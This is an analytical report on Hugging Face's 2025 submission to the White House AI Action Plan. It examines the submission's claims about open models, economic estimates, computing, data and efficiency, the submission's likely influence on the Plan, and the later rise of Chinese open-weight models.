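# Hugging Face's 2025 submission to the White House AI Action Plan

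## The government's request and Hugging Face's answer

In March 2025 Hugging Face, a US company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, answered a White House call for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. The company argued that AI which anyone can download, study and adapt makes the United States more competitive and secure, and asked the government for computing, data and standards to support such AI. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Plan), which includes a section on encouraging open models.

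### The request

In the first week of his second term, Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, on 20 January 2025, and signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January. The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

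Two weeks later, on 6 February, the government published a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting public comment before an agency settles a policy. The comments went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which later drafted the Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) allowed one response per person or institution, of at most 15 pages, by 15 March. It listed about twenty suggested topics, including open source development, energy consumption and efficiency, cybersecurity, and technical and safety standards, so Hugging Face's concerns were already on the agenda. The stated purpose was somewhat different, though, as the Plan was meant to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation".

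The government received more than 10,000 comments, which the White House (2025) published in April. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later found that about 755 came from companies, non-profits, academics and other organised bodies. Individuals wrote the rest, and nearly all of them were worried about AI companies training on copyrighted work.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

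The dispute over openness is mostly about who can have a copy of a model's weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send their questions to servers run by the developer or a partner, and the developer can change the model, raise the price or end the service. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which Hugging Face uses for comparison in its submission, is a closed model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025 but withheld the training data, so outsiders could run and modify R1 but couldn't check what it had learned from. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training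 procedure. One example is OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory known as Ai2. Hugging Face calls such models "maximally open" in its submission.

"Open source" is less clearly defined, and the groups that lobbied for it in 2025 disagreed on its meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, released a definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code, and either the training data or enough information about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, according to the OSI's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025). The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits, thought it was too early to define the term. In its own comment, it used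 "open" to mean only that the weights were public under a licence that permits research and commercial use.

The Plan ended up closer to the Alliance's position. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy, describes open-source and open-weight models as those that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify. It notes that academic research often needs the training data too, but it doesn't make releasing that data a condition of its support, so an agency could follow the Plan without ever helping anyone build a fully open model.

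### What Hugging Face is and what it asked for

Hugging Face trains some small models, but it mainly hosts other people's. In the submission, Hugging Face (2025) reported 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models, and described its platform as the most widely used for sharing machine-learning systems. The company also maintains free software, notably a library called Transformers, that developers use to load and run models. Public models are free to download. The company makes money by selling subscriptions with extra features to individuals and businesses, and by renting out computers on which customers can run the models they find.

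This gives Hugging Face a commercial interest in the policies it recommended. It gets more visitors and potential customers when more laboratories publish weights instead of keeping them secret, or when more businesses run published models themselves. The submission emphasizes the company's commitment to openness but doesn't mention its revenue. It also draws a fair amount of its evidence from the company's own products. OlympicCoder, the small coding model it compares with Claude 3.7, came out of a Hugging Face project, as did the SmolLM models it cites as examples of efficiency. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, and companies that sell closed models had their own interests. But Hugging Face's claim that its own model beat a competitor's needs independent verification.

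Three members of staff, Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman, signed the document, which the company sent on 14 March, a day before the deadline. They grouped sixteen recommendations under three pillars:

- **Open and open-source AI.** The government should fund shared computing and data, partly by expanding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that lends researchers both, so that universities and small firms can build on one another's work.
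- **Efficient and reliable adoption.** It should pay for research into models that need less computing and energy, and set federal standards for measuring efficiency, so that organisations without large budgets can use AI.
- **Security and standards.** It should see to it that anyone using AI where security is at stake knows how the system was built, and should carry over to AI the working habits of open-source software security.

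In its blog post on the submission, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), Hugging Face says that different security needs call for different degrees of openness. Fully open models suit the most demanding safety certifications, while open-weight models suit organisations that must keep their information on machines cut off from the internet.

OSTP framed its question around burdens the government might lift, but Hugging Face mostly proposed things for the government to build, fund or measure. Its language was closest to the administration's when it asked for "streamlined compliance pathways" to reduce the legal barriers to sharing data, and even there it also asked for clearer rules on consent and anonymisation.

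### The Plan that followed

The Plan appeared 181 days after the executive order. It has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure in the United States, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Each pillar has roughly a dozen objectives, and each objective has a paragraph of reasoning and a short list of actions, many with a lead agency attached. There are more than 90 actions in all. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who did most of the drafting, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he had looked for steps agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. He also pointed out that the document contains no "shalls"; it is advice and has no legal force of its own. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that do bind federal agencies, on ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, permits for data centres,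 and exports of American AI. No order accompanied the section on open models. That section is in the first pillar and recommends five actions. Only the last, a plan to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses, mentions open models. The other four concern access to computing and the direction of federal research.

### Did the submission make a difference?

Every respondent had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution", so the lack of attribution in the Plan doesn't show whether it drew on Hugging Face's submission.

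Resemblance is also weak evidence, because other respondents made similar requests. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) described support for open source as a theme of the comments as a whole. The AI Alliance also wanted Congress to make NAIRR permanent through legislation, and asked that agencies stop preferring proprietary models. The Open Source Initiative asked that the Plan encourage open-source AI in the public and private sectors and adopt the Initiative's definition of it. In its summary of its own comment, Ai2 (2025) called for funding many kinds of institutions that would share models, data and code.

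The Alliance opposed export controls on open models, and Ai2 warned against burdensome rules for open-source AI, but Hugging Face raised neither point. Hugging Face and the Alliance did know each other's work. Hugging Face recommended expanding a dataset catalogue run by the Alliance, and the Alliance cited a safety leaderboard hosted on Hugging Face. Where the Plan matches a request the groups shared, nobody outside OSTP can say which submission the drafters drew on, if any.

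The number of commenters requesting a policy does not seem to have had much effect on whether the Plan included it. Copyright was the main concern of individual commenters, but the IAPP found no mention of it in the Plan. Federal privacy law, which organisations often requested, is also missing. The Plan does support open models, but this already fitted what the administration wanted.

Ball, one of the Plan's drafters, told Statecraft that many comments helped him and a few were extremely useful, giving as an example a set of specific proposals on power for data centres. But he also said that he had done most of the research behind the Plan before he joined the White House, and that by late April the draft was about 75 per cent the same as the published version. Comments closed on 15 March, so a submission like Hugging Face's could have shaped most of the text only in the following six weeks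 or so. After that, Ball was mainly negotiating with agencies.

Dean Ball had his own reason for supporting open models. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said in 2026 that he had taken up AI policy because he expected the government to want control over a technology on which people's liberty would depend, and that open weights were the "insurance policy" against this. This argument does not appear in the Plan's section on open models, which covers start-ups, sensitive data, research and America's standing abroad, and Hugging Face did not make it either. A few months later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" but said he found the economics and the national security picture "pretty rough".

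Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who also worked on the Plan, begins his account with China. In Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, recorded in July 2026, he recalled being called in before he was sworn in to brief officials on DeepSeek, because people up to and including the president wanted to know why the model was doing so well. Asked why open weights matter, he named control, customisation and cost. The submission gives almost exactly these reasons for companies' use of open models, with "reduced vendor lock-in" in place of control. The overlap is weak evidence of Hugging Face's influence, because these are the stock arguments for open models and Krishnan was speaking sixteen months after the submission went in. Both men were also speaking after they had left government, about a document they are proud of, and people in that position may well remember their own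 ideas better than other people's.

People could also reach the White House outside the formal comment process. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote Ai2's comment, disclosed in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that he had spoken privately with White House staff. He thought the Plan backed open models "for the right reasons", but he had not expected its item on small and medium-sized businesses, so that item probably did not come from him. A week after the Plan's release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that "many were surprised" to find open models among the administration's priorities.

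Most likely, Hugging Face reinforced a view the drafters already held. To support a stronger claim, the plan would have to match a request that few others had made. The submission includes requests absent from the AI Alliance's and the Open Source Initiative's comments: an efficiency rating for models similar to Energy Star, the US government's label for appliances; a share of publicly funded computing reserved for open-source projects; and tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data repositories. Others may have proposed each of these among the 10,000 comments, but a match would at least reduce the number of possible sources.

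## The claim that open models make the United States more competitive

Hugging Face first argues that a company can spend much less on research by building on a published model, because training a capable one from scratch is expensive. The company can then train the model further on its own data for work that a general-purpose service may do badly. Because it holds a copy, it also doesn't depend on one supplier's prices or plans. Hugging Face adds that open models have caught up with closed ones and in some cases overtaken them, which matters because the other advantages would count for little if open models were much worse.

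On the national economy, Hugging Face cites estimates that open-source software returns thousands of times what is invested in it, and concludes that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science".

The argument is missing a step. Chinese and German start-ups can download the same free models as American ones. Cheap models make American companies more productive, but they make the country more competitive only if Americans use them better than foreigners do, or if the country benefits from being where the models come from. Hugging Face says little about either condition. The closest it comes is a remark in its section on security that investing in open-source software would help the United States lead in setting global standards.

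### Had open models caught up?

Hugging Face names two models as evidence. One is OLMo 2, which it says matches OpenAI's o1-mini. Ai2 released the largest version, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), on 13 March 2025, a day before Hugging Face sent its submission. Ai2's announcement, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), instead compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The difference matters because o1-mini, unlike GPT-4o mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Someone at Hugging Face most likely confused the names "o1-mini" and "GPT-4o mini".

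Even the win over GPT-4o mini is a little uncertain, because Ai2 took that model's scores from an earlier report and warned that formatting problems had caused large drops on some tests. Ai2's results still help Hugging Face's case. An American laboratory's fully open model performed about as well as Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a third of the training cost.

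The other model, OlympicCoder, is Hugging Face's own. The submission says in one passage that it beats Claude on "complex math questions" and in another that it does so on "coding performance". The test was in fact a set of programming problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest to which each country sends four secondary-school students. Contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem and earn partial marks for solving easier versions of the problem.

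Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a progress report from three days before the submission, explains how the company applied these rules to more than 40 models. The company had each model write 50 solutions to every part of a problem, then chose which to submit, starting with the last part (usually the full problem) and preferring longer answers. OlympicCoder, which has 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But no model scored well enough for a medal, which about half of the human contestants win. OpenAI's o1 came closest.

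OlympicCoder, a specialist model, beat a general-purpose model at its own subject, in a test that its makers ran. Hugging Face also noticed that when it asked OlympicCoder an ordinary question, such as the capital of Switzerland, the model stopped reasoning step by step and behaved like the model it was built from. These results are good evidence that customisation works, but they don't show that open models in general had caught up.

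Broader evidence came later in 2025 from Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, who studied five months of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. According to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, they found that open models averaged about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on benchmarks. Open models usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. They cost 23 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), compared with $1.86 for closed models.

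Yet closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of the tokens and took almost 96 per cent of the revenue, even among customers Nagle considered unusually willing to try open ones. He attributed this partly to real switching costs and partly to misconceptions about quality and privacy. Another possibility is that some customers highly value the missing 10 per cent of performance, and a model that is always three months behind may never be the best available.

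### The Chinese models behind OlympicCoder

Hugging Face made OlympicCoder by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to imitate close to 100,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a technique called distillation. The problems came from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Under the 50-submission limit, the larger OlympicCoder model outscored R1, which is about twenty times its size.

Within two months of R1's release, another company had used it to make a smaller model that was better at one task. This is a good illustration of open development, since nobody outside Anthropic could have retrained Claude in this way.

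OlympicCoder is much weaker evidence of American leadership, because it was built using models from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The submission never mentions either company or China. If American companies only need models that are good and cheap, Chinese ones will do, and the government has little reason to pay for alternatives. If it matters who makes the models, OlympicCoder suggests that the United States had already fallen behind in the area where Hugging Face wanted it to lead.

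### The economic estimates

According to the submission, open systems have an estimated "2000x multiplier effect", so $4 billion of investment could generate $8 trillion for the companies using them. The numbers come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. Whitacre (2024) goes through the calculation in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*.

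The researchers estimated that it would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite the most widely used open-source packages once if the code disappeared. They estimated that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to write its own version. Suppose package i costs cᵢ to write and nᵢ companies use it. The lower figure is the sum of all the cᵢ, and the higher is the sum of all the cᵢ × nᵢ. Dividing the higher figure by the lower gives about 2,100, which is the average number of companies using a package, weighted by the cost of writing it.

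The $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion figures are both hypothetical costs of replacing the same code, so comparing them doesn't show a return on investment. The higher figure is the cost if thousands of companies each wrote identical software, but most would buy it from whoever wrote it first. Whitacre, a software developer, points out that the researchers consider this case in an appendix and arrive at $177 million. That is less than the cost of writing the code once, so it can hardly be the software's true value either. But the estimate falls from trillions to millions when one assumption changes, which makes it a poor basis for a budget request.

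The estimate also covers packages that already have many users, but a new package earns a comparable return only if thousands of companies adopt it. The value is concentrated, too: heise online's *Harvard study* reports that about 3,000 developers account for some 95 per cent of it. AI models may return less than ordinary software because better ones replace them within months. In a later study of AI models, Nagle and Yue estimated that moving to open models wherever these were better value would save about $25 billion a year worldwide, not counting the cost of switching.

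Hugging Face also says that the average country would lose 2.2 per cent of its GDP without open-source contributions. The figure comes from *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software* (Blind and Schubert, 2023), which compared 32 countries between 2000 and 2018 and measured contributions by the code changes that people in each country uploaded to GitHub. A country's GDP rose by about 0.049 per cent when the rest of the world's contributions rose by 1 per cent, but fell by about 0.027 per cent when its own contributions rose by the same amount. Blind and Schubert multiplied the difference, 0.022, by 100 to represent the loss of all contributions.

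That last step extends the method beyond the small percentage changes it describes. With the same coefficients, halving all contributions would lower GDP by about 1.5 per cent, and cutting them by 90 per cent would lower it by about 5 per cent. The formula gives no sensible answer when contributions are zero.

The negative effect of a country's own contributions is a bigger problem for Hugging Face. On average, countries gained from others' open-source work but lost from their own, which Blind and Schubert attribute to foreigners using the code without paying. Taken alone, that would be a reason to leave open-source work to others. However, the effect of their own contributions was positive in large countries, where more of the benefit stays at home. This favours the United States and is the paper's most useful result for Hugging Face's argument, but the company cited only the average.

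*The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*, a study by Blind, Böhm and colleagues for the European Commission, is the source of the remaining figure, €65 to €95 billion added to European GDP in 2018. Schubert was a co-author, so the two GDP estimates are not independent. They also don't agree very well. CIRCLE (2023), a research centre at Lund University where Schubert works, calculates that 2.2 per cent of GDP would be about $400 billion a year for the EU. When Blind and Schubert ran their analysis on EU countries alone, the net effect was 0.8 per cent, or around $145 billion on the same basis.

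The European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021) compares the €65 to €95 billion with roughly €1 billion of investment by companies. OpenForum Europe's *The Impact of Open Source on the EU Economy* (2022) explains that the €1 billion is the estimated pay for work equal to 16,000 full-time jobs. It also gives the study's benefit-to-cost ratio as slightly above 10 to 1, or slightly above 4 to 1 if hardware and other capital costs are included. Hugging Face could therefore have used a real cost-benefit estimate from a study it cites in the same paragraph as the 2000x figure. That estimate is 200 to 500 times lower than 2000x.

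A return of 4 to 1 would still be a good reason to fund shared software. However, none of these studies measures AI models, and only Blind and Schubert's examines whether the country doing the work gets the benefit.

### The White House's reasons

The Plan's section on open models contains none of these figures. In the text archived by AGORA, the White House gives three practical reasons for supporting such models: start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, many businesses and governments cannot send their sensitive data to an outside vendor, and academics need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Hugging Face had made versions of the first two arguments.

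The fourth reason in the Plan is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. That gives them "geostrategic value", according to the White House, which wants the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". This supplies the step missing from Hugging Face's argument, which is that the United States gains an advantage when other countries build on its models. The section doesn't name China, but elsewhere in the Plan the White House tells government evaluators to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

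Some officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that members of the administration were worried about China benefiting from knowledge that Americans share. Both views can be right, since publishing a model spreads both influence and know-how. Whether open models make the United States more competitive depends on which effect is larger, and the White House offers no estimate.

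The Plan also leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", which Hugging Face had not requested. This reassures companies that the government won't force them to publish their weights, and suggests that it won't stop them either. But this means that if the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, the government can only make open models easier to build and adopt, which the Plan's recommended actions are meant to do.

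### Delangue and the China argument

Soon after the Plan's release, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue argued in VentureBeat that open models are a key to winning the AI race against China, an argument his company had left out of its March submission. He wrote that R1 had become the most-liked model ever on Hugging Face within days, and that "for the first time, American AI was being built on Chinese foundations". Meanwhile, American companies, which had led open research between 2016 and 2020, were becoming less open. He warned that a country that falls behind in open-source AI may fall behind in AI altogether, because closed systems also depend on open research and tools.

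OlympicCoder, which Hugging Face had presented to the White House as a success, was already an example of what Delangue described. His main point about the direction of the market was right, but he overstated how open the Chinese laboratories were. He credited them with sharing their data as well as their models, although DeepSeek had not released R1's training data.

### Chinese models in American products

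Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through downloads from Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, around the time the White House published the Plan. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Chinese models took the lead in quality earlier. On Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, three months before Hugging Face wrote its submission.

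Download counts are a rough measure. Automated software tests inflate them, especially for small models, and a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers counts as one download. Lambert also campaigns for more American open models. But other measures show a similar pattern. Chinese models accounted for 72.7 per cent of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2026 and 70 per cent of new adaptations by that February. Meta was once the leading American developer of open models, but its share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in a year. Some American models did succeed, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and a large Nvidia model, which both did far better than is usual for models of their size.

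Academic research, where the White House hoped American models would become the standard, shows a similar pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among research papers that relied on a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The investigation found that companies choose these models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Hugging Face had given largely the same reasons for adopting open models. The chairs concluded that no American open-weight model was competitive on price and performance.

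IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the companies told investigators. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only when an outside developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models.

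The evidence is mixed on whether this amounts to dependence, as the chairs claim. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer, and a model already on a company's servers keeps working whatever its developer does later. Future versions pose a greater risk. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

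They also argue that Chinese developers reached this position partly by using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from closed American models and training on those answers. If so, keeping weights secret did not prevent rivals from copying some of a model's abilities. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative. The Plan had called for leading American open models sixteen months earlier.

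### Amazon's Ergo and the remaining gap

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office tasks. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its main competitors, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A selection of these scores shows how much the gap between open and closed models depends on the task.

| Test | Ergo (open, US) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, China) | Best closed model listed |
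|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AutomationBench-AA, professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

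On DeepSWE, Kimi beats every closed model in the comparison. On the scientific and long-horizon tests, the best closed model scores 2 to 3.5 times as high as the best open one. Hugging Face's statement that open models have caught up is therefore true for some work but badly wrong for the hardest tasks. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo falls between the current closed models and the previous generation, such as GPT-5.5, which scored 55.3.

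Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model on all seven coding tests that Amazon reports. It is less clear whether Ergo is better than Kimi, which it beats on all three of Amazon's private tests but only one of the nine public ones. Competitors cannot have trained on the private questions, but Amazon wrote them and drew them from its own businesses. Amazon measured Ergo's cost at $1.41 per coding task, about 10 per cent less than Kimi's, so an American company no longer has to pay much more to avoid a Chinese model. If DoorDash's experience is typical, many companies could switch quickly.

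Amazon has a commercial reason to publish Ergo's weights, because it can earn money from hosting a model that it gives away. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download the model from Hugging Face or run it through Amazon's cloud service. A laboratory that depends on selling access to its best model has much less reason to publish that model's weights.

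## Public computing, shared data and efficient models

Hugging Face asked the government to help supply computing and data, and to fund research into models that need less computing. Computing and data are both expensive, and a university laboratory or start-up that wants to publish a model usually has to find them first, whereas Amazon already had the computers it needed to train Ergo.

### Computing

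The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, models, datasets and software, and researchers and teachers apply to use them. Hugging Face, which takes part in the pilot, asked the government to fully implement and expand NAIRR. It also wanted a portion of all publicly funded computing set aside for open-source AI projects, to benefit small teams and companies.

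The second request is more ambitious because it would tie public money to published results. But the submission doesn't specify how large the portion should be or what a project would have to release to qualify. Since people disagree about what "open source" means in AI, a company might accept free computing, publish only its model's weights, and keep its data and code private.

Three of the five actions in the Plan's section on open models concern computing. The first is to improve the financial market for computing power. In the text archived by AGORA, the White House says that buyers who need a lot of computing must often sign long contracts with large cloud companies, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. It proposes spot and forward markets like those for commodities. On a spot market, buyers pay today's price for immediate delivery, while a forward contract fixes a price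 now for delivery later. A laboratory could then buy three weeks of computing for a training run, perhaps from a company whose processors would otherwise sit idle.

Such a market could lower prices and shorten contracts, but buyers would still have to pay. It would therefore help a start-up with investors more than a university group with a small grant, and it would help closed models as much as open ones. The government had not created one by 27 August 2026, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. That month, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on platforms for financing computing. These would let investors put money into AI infrastructure, which may get more of it built, but they would not create a market where a laboratory could rent processors by the week.

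NAIRR made more progress. The Plan's second and third actions were to bring more private computing, models and data into the pilot and to build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it. Within six weeks of the Plan, NSF invited proposals in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that a year later NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and awarded $35 million over five years. The new operations centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that contribute resources. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

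The award comes to $7 million a year. It pays for operation and coordination but not for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for proposals. The amount of computing available therefore still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. Hugging Face got a lasting NAIRR with limited assurance that it will grow. The White House's July 2026 announcement of more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, its programme on AI for science, gives a sense of the administration's priorities. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the $35 million award excludes the value of the contributed computing.

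Estimates of NAIRR's reach vary with what people count. The Wilson Center reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. NSF reports over 800 research projects, and Bruch about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Even Bruch's count averages only about 360 a year nationwide. None of these figures shows how many projects published a model, so it is hard to tell how much NAIRR has done for open AI. Neither the Plan nor NSF's announcement of the operations centre sets aside computing for open-source projects.

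### Data

Hugging Face argued that data was becoming as much of a barrier as computing. Publishers were signing licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with closed developers, and the company said that good data now cost nearly as much as the computing for a frontier model, or more. It gave no breakdown of either cost, so the comparison is hard to check, but small laboratories cannot afford deals of that size.

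The submission doesn't mention that developers of fully open models also have more trouble licensing training data. A closed developer can license a newspaper's archive and train on it without publishing it, but a fully open developer has to publish its training data, and few newspapers would sell the right to give their archive to everyone. Even a well-funded open developer therefore mostly needs material that anyone may redistribute, such as old books and government records.

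Hugging Face asked the government to support the Institutional Data Initiative's work to digitise public collections at the Boston Public Library. The Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, praised the same initiative in a May 2025 comment published by the Open Source Initiative. The group argued that the government should pay for datasets that everyone can use because companies may have little interest in doing so. Public data would make it cheaper to enter the market, but closed developers could add the same data to what they had licensed, so those who can buy more would keep their advantage.

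The submission's other two requests on data are less developed. It proposed tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public repositories, but didn't explain how to value a dataset for tax purposes. It also proposed data trusts for fields such as healthcare and climate science. In a data trust, an independent body typically holds the data and lets approved users work with it under agreed rules. This is a sensible way to use medical records, but a model trained on them couldn't be fully open, because nobody could publish the records.

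The Plan contains neither the tax incentives nor anything on the price of licensed text. It does include several measures on scientific data:

- Reviewers of grant applications would consider the datasets that applicants had released from earlier funded work.
- Federally funded researchers would have to disclose any non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models used in their research.
- NSF and the Department of Energy would set up secure computing environments for work on restricted federal data.
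- Government scientists would recommend minimum quality standards for data used in training, and would explore sequencing the genomes of species on federal land.

The first measure has the same aim as Hugging Face's tax incentive but covers only federal grant applicants. The secure environments are the Plan's closest equivalent to data trusts, though the government would run them instead of an independent body. The Plan would help developers of open protein or materials models a good deal, but it would do very little for developers of open language models, who need books, journalism and conversation.

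NSF has since funded this kind of data, announcing $83 million for scientific data systems in July 2026. One of these systems will connect data repositories to computing resources, including NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026), a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin.

### Making models smaller

Hugging Face's remaining approach was to reduce the amount of computing that people need. It named three techniques for this: quantization, pruning and distillation.

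Quantization means storing each weight less precisely. Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes up 3.5 GB and fits easily on an ordinary laptop. The file also has to store scaling factors, and one 16-bit factor for every 64 weights, for example, brings the total to about 3.7 GB. The smaller model can also run faster and use less energy, because the processor reads about a quarter as much data from memory for each new token.

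Quantization introduces rounding errors. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Most of the errors are small and many cancel out, but they can add up over a long calculation. A model may get noticeably worse at rare facts, less common languages or long chains of reasoning even if its average test score hardly changes. Anyone who plans to rely on a quantized model should test it on their own task.

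Pruning removes weights that contribute little to a model's output. Removing individual weights leaves scattered zeros, and many processors run the resulting model no faster than before. Removing whole rows or layers saves more time but tends to reduce accuracy more, so engineers usually train the model further to recover the lost accuracy.

Distillation, the technique behind OlympicCoder, trains a small model on examples from a larger one. The small model may lose abilities those examples don't cover, which would explain why OlympicCoder reasoned poorly about ordinary questions.

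Hugging Face wrote that these techniques greatly reduce computing "while maintaining performance", which is true for many uses but too strong as a general statement. It also wrote that work which needed more than 100 billion parameters two years earlier now needed only 2 billion. At 16 bits per weight, that would shrink the model's weights from more than 200 GB to 4 GB. The submission doesn't specify the tasks, and the gap between open and closed models on Amazon's hardest tests suggests that the choice of task matters a lot.

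Efficiency is only partly an argument for openness. People need the weights to quantize or prune a model, so only users of open models can decide for themselves how much quality to give up for speed. But closed developers can use the same techniques and pass on the savings in lower prices. Hugging Face also cited a survey in which 51 per cent of companies using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, compared with 41 per cent of other companies. Firms with good engineers are probably more likely both to choose open software and to profit from it, which may explain the difference.

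### Electricity

Hugging Face wanted research to concentrate on inference, the running of a trained model, because a developer trains a model once or a few times but people may use it billions of times. Suppose, for illustration, that training uses 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity and each answer uses half a watt-hour. At 100 million answers a day, inference would match the energy used in training after 200 days, or 20 billion answers, and its share of the total would keep growing after that.

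To show that electricity was becoming scarce, Hugging Face cited an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that data centres could use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2026, roughly double their 2022 level. The agency's later figures are much lower, though part of the gap may come from differences in what it counted. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, and its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand grew by 17 per cent that year. Another year at that rate would bring the total to about 570 TWh in 2026, a little over half the figure in the submission. Hugging Face was right that consumption was rising, but the IEA now projects 950 TWh in 2030, still below the level the submission gave for 2026.

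The IEA also found that the energy needed for each AI task is falling faster than efficiency has ever improved in the history of energy, yet total consumption is rising because more people use AI and because AI agents use a lot of energy. Hugging Face wanted efficient models partly so that more organisations would adopt them, but wider adoption uses up some of the energy saved. Small models still suit a small firm's budget, but these findings weaken the case that they will relieve pressure on the grid.

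### An energy rating for models

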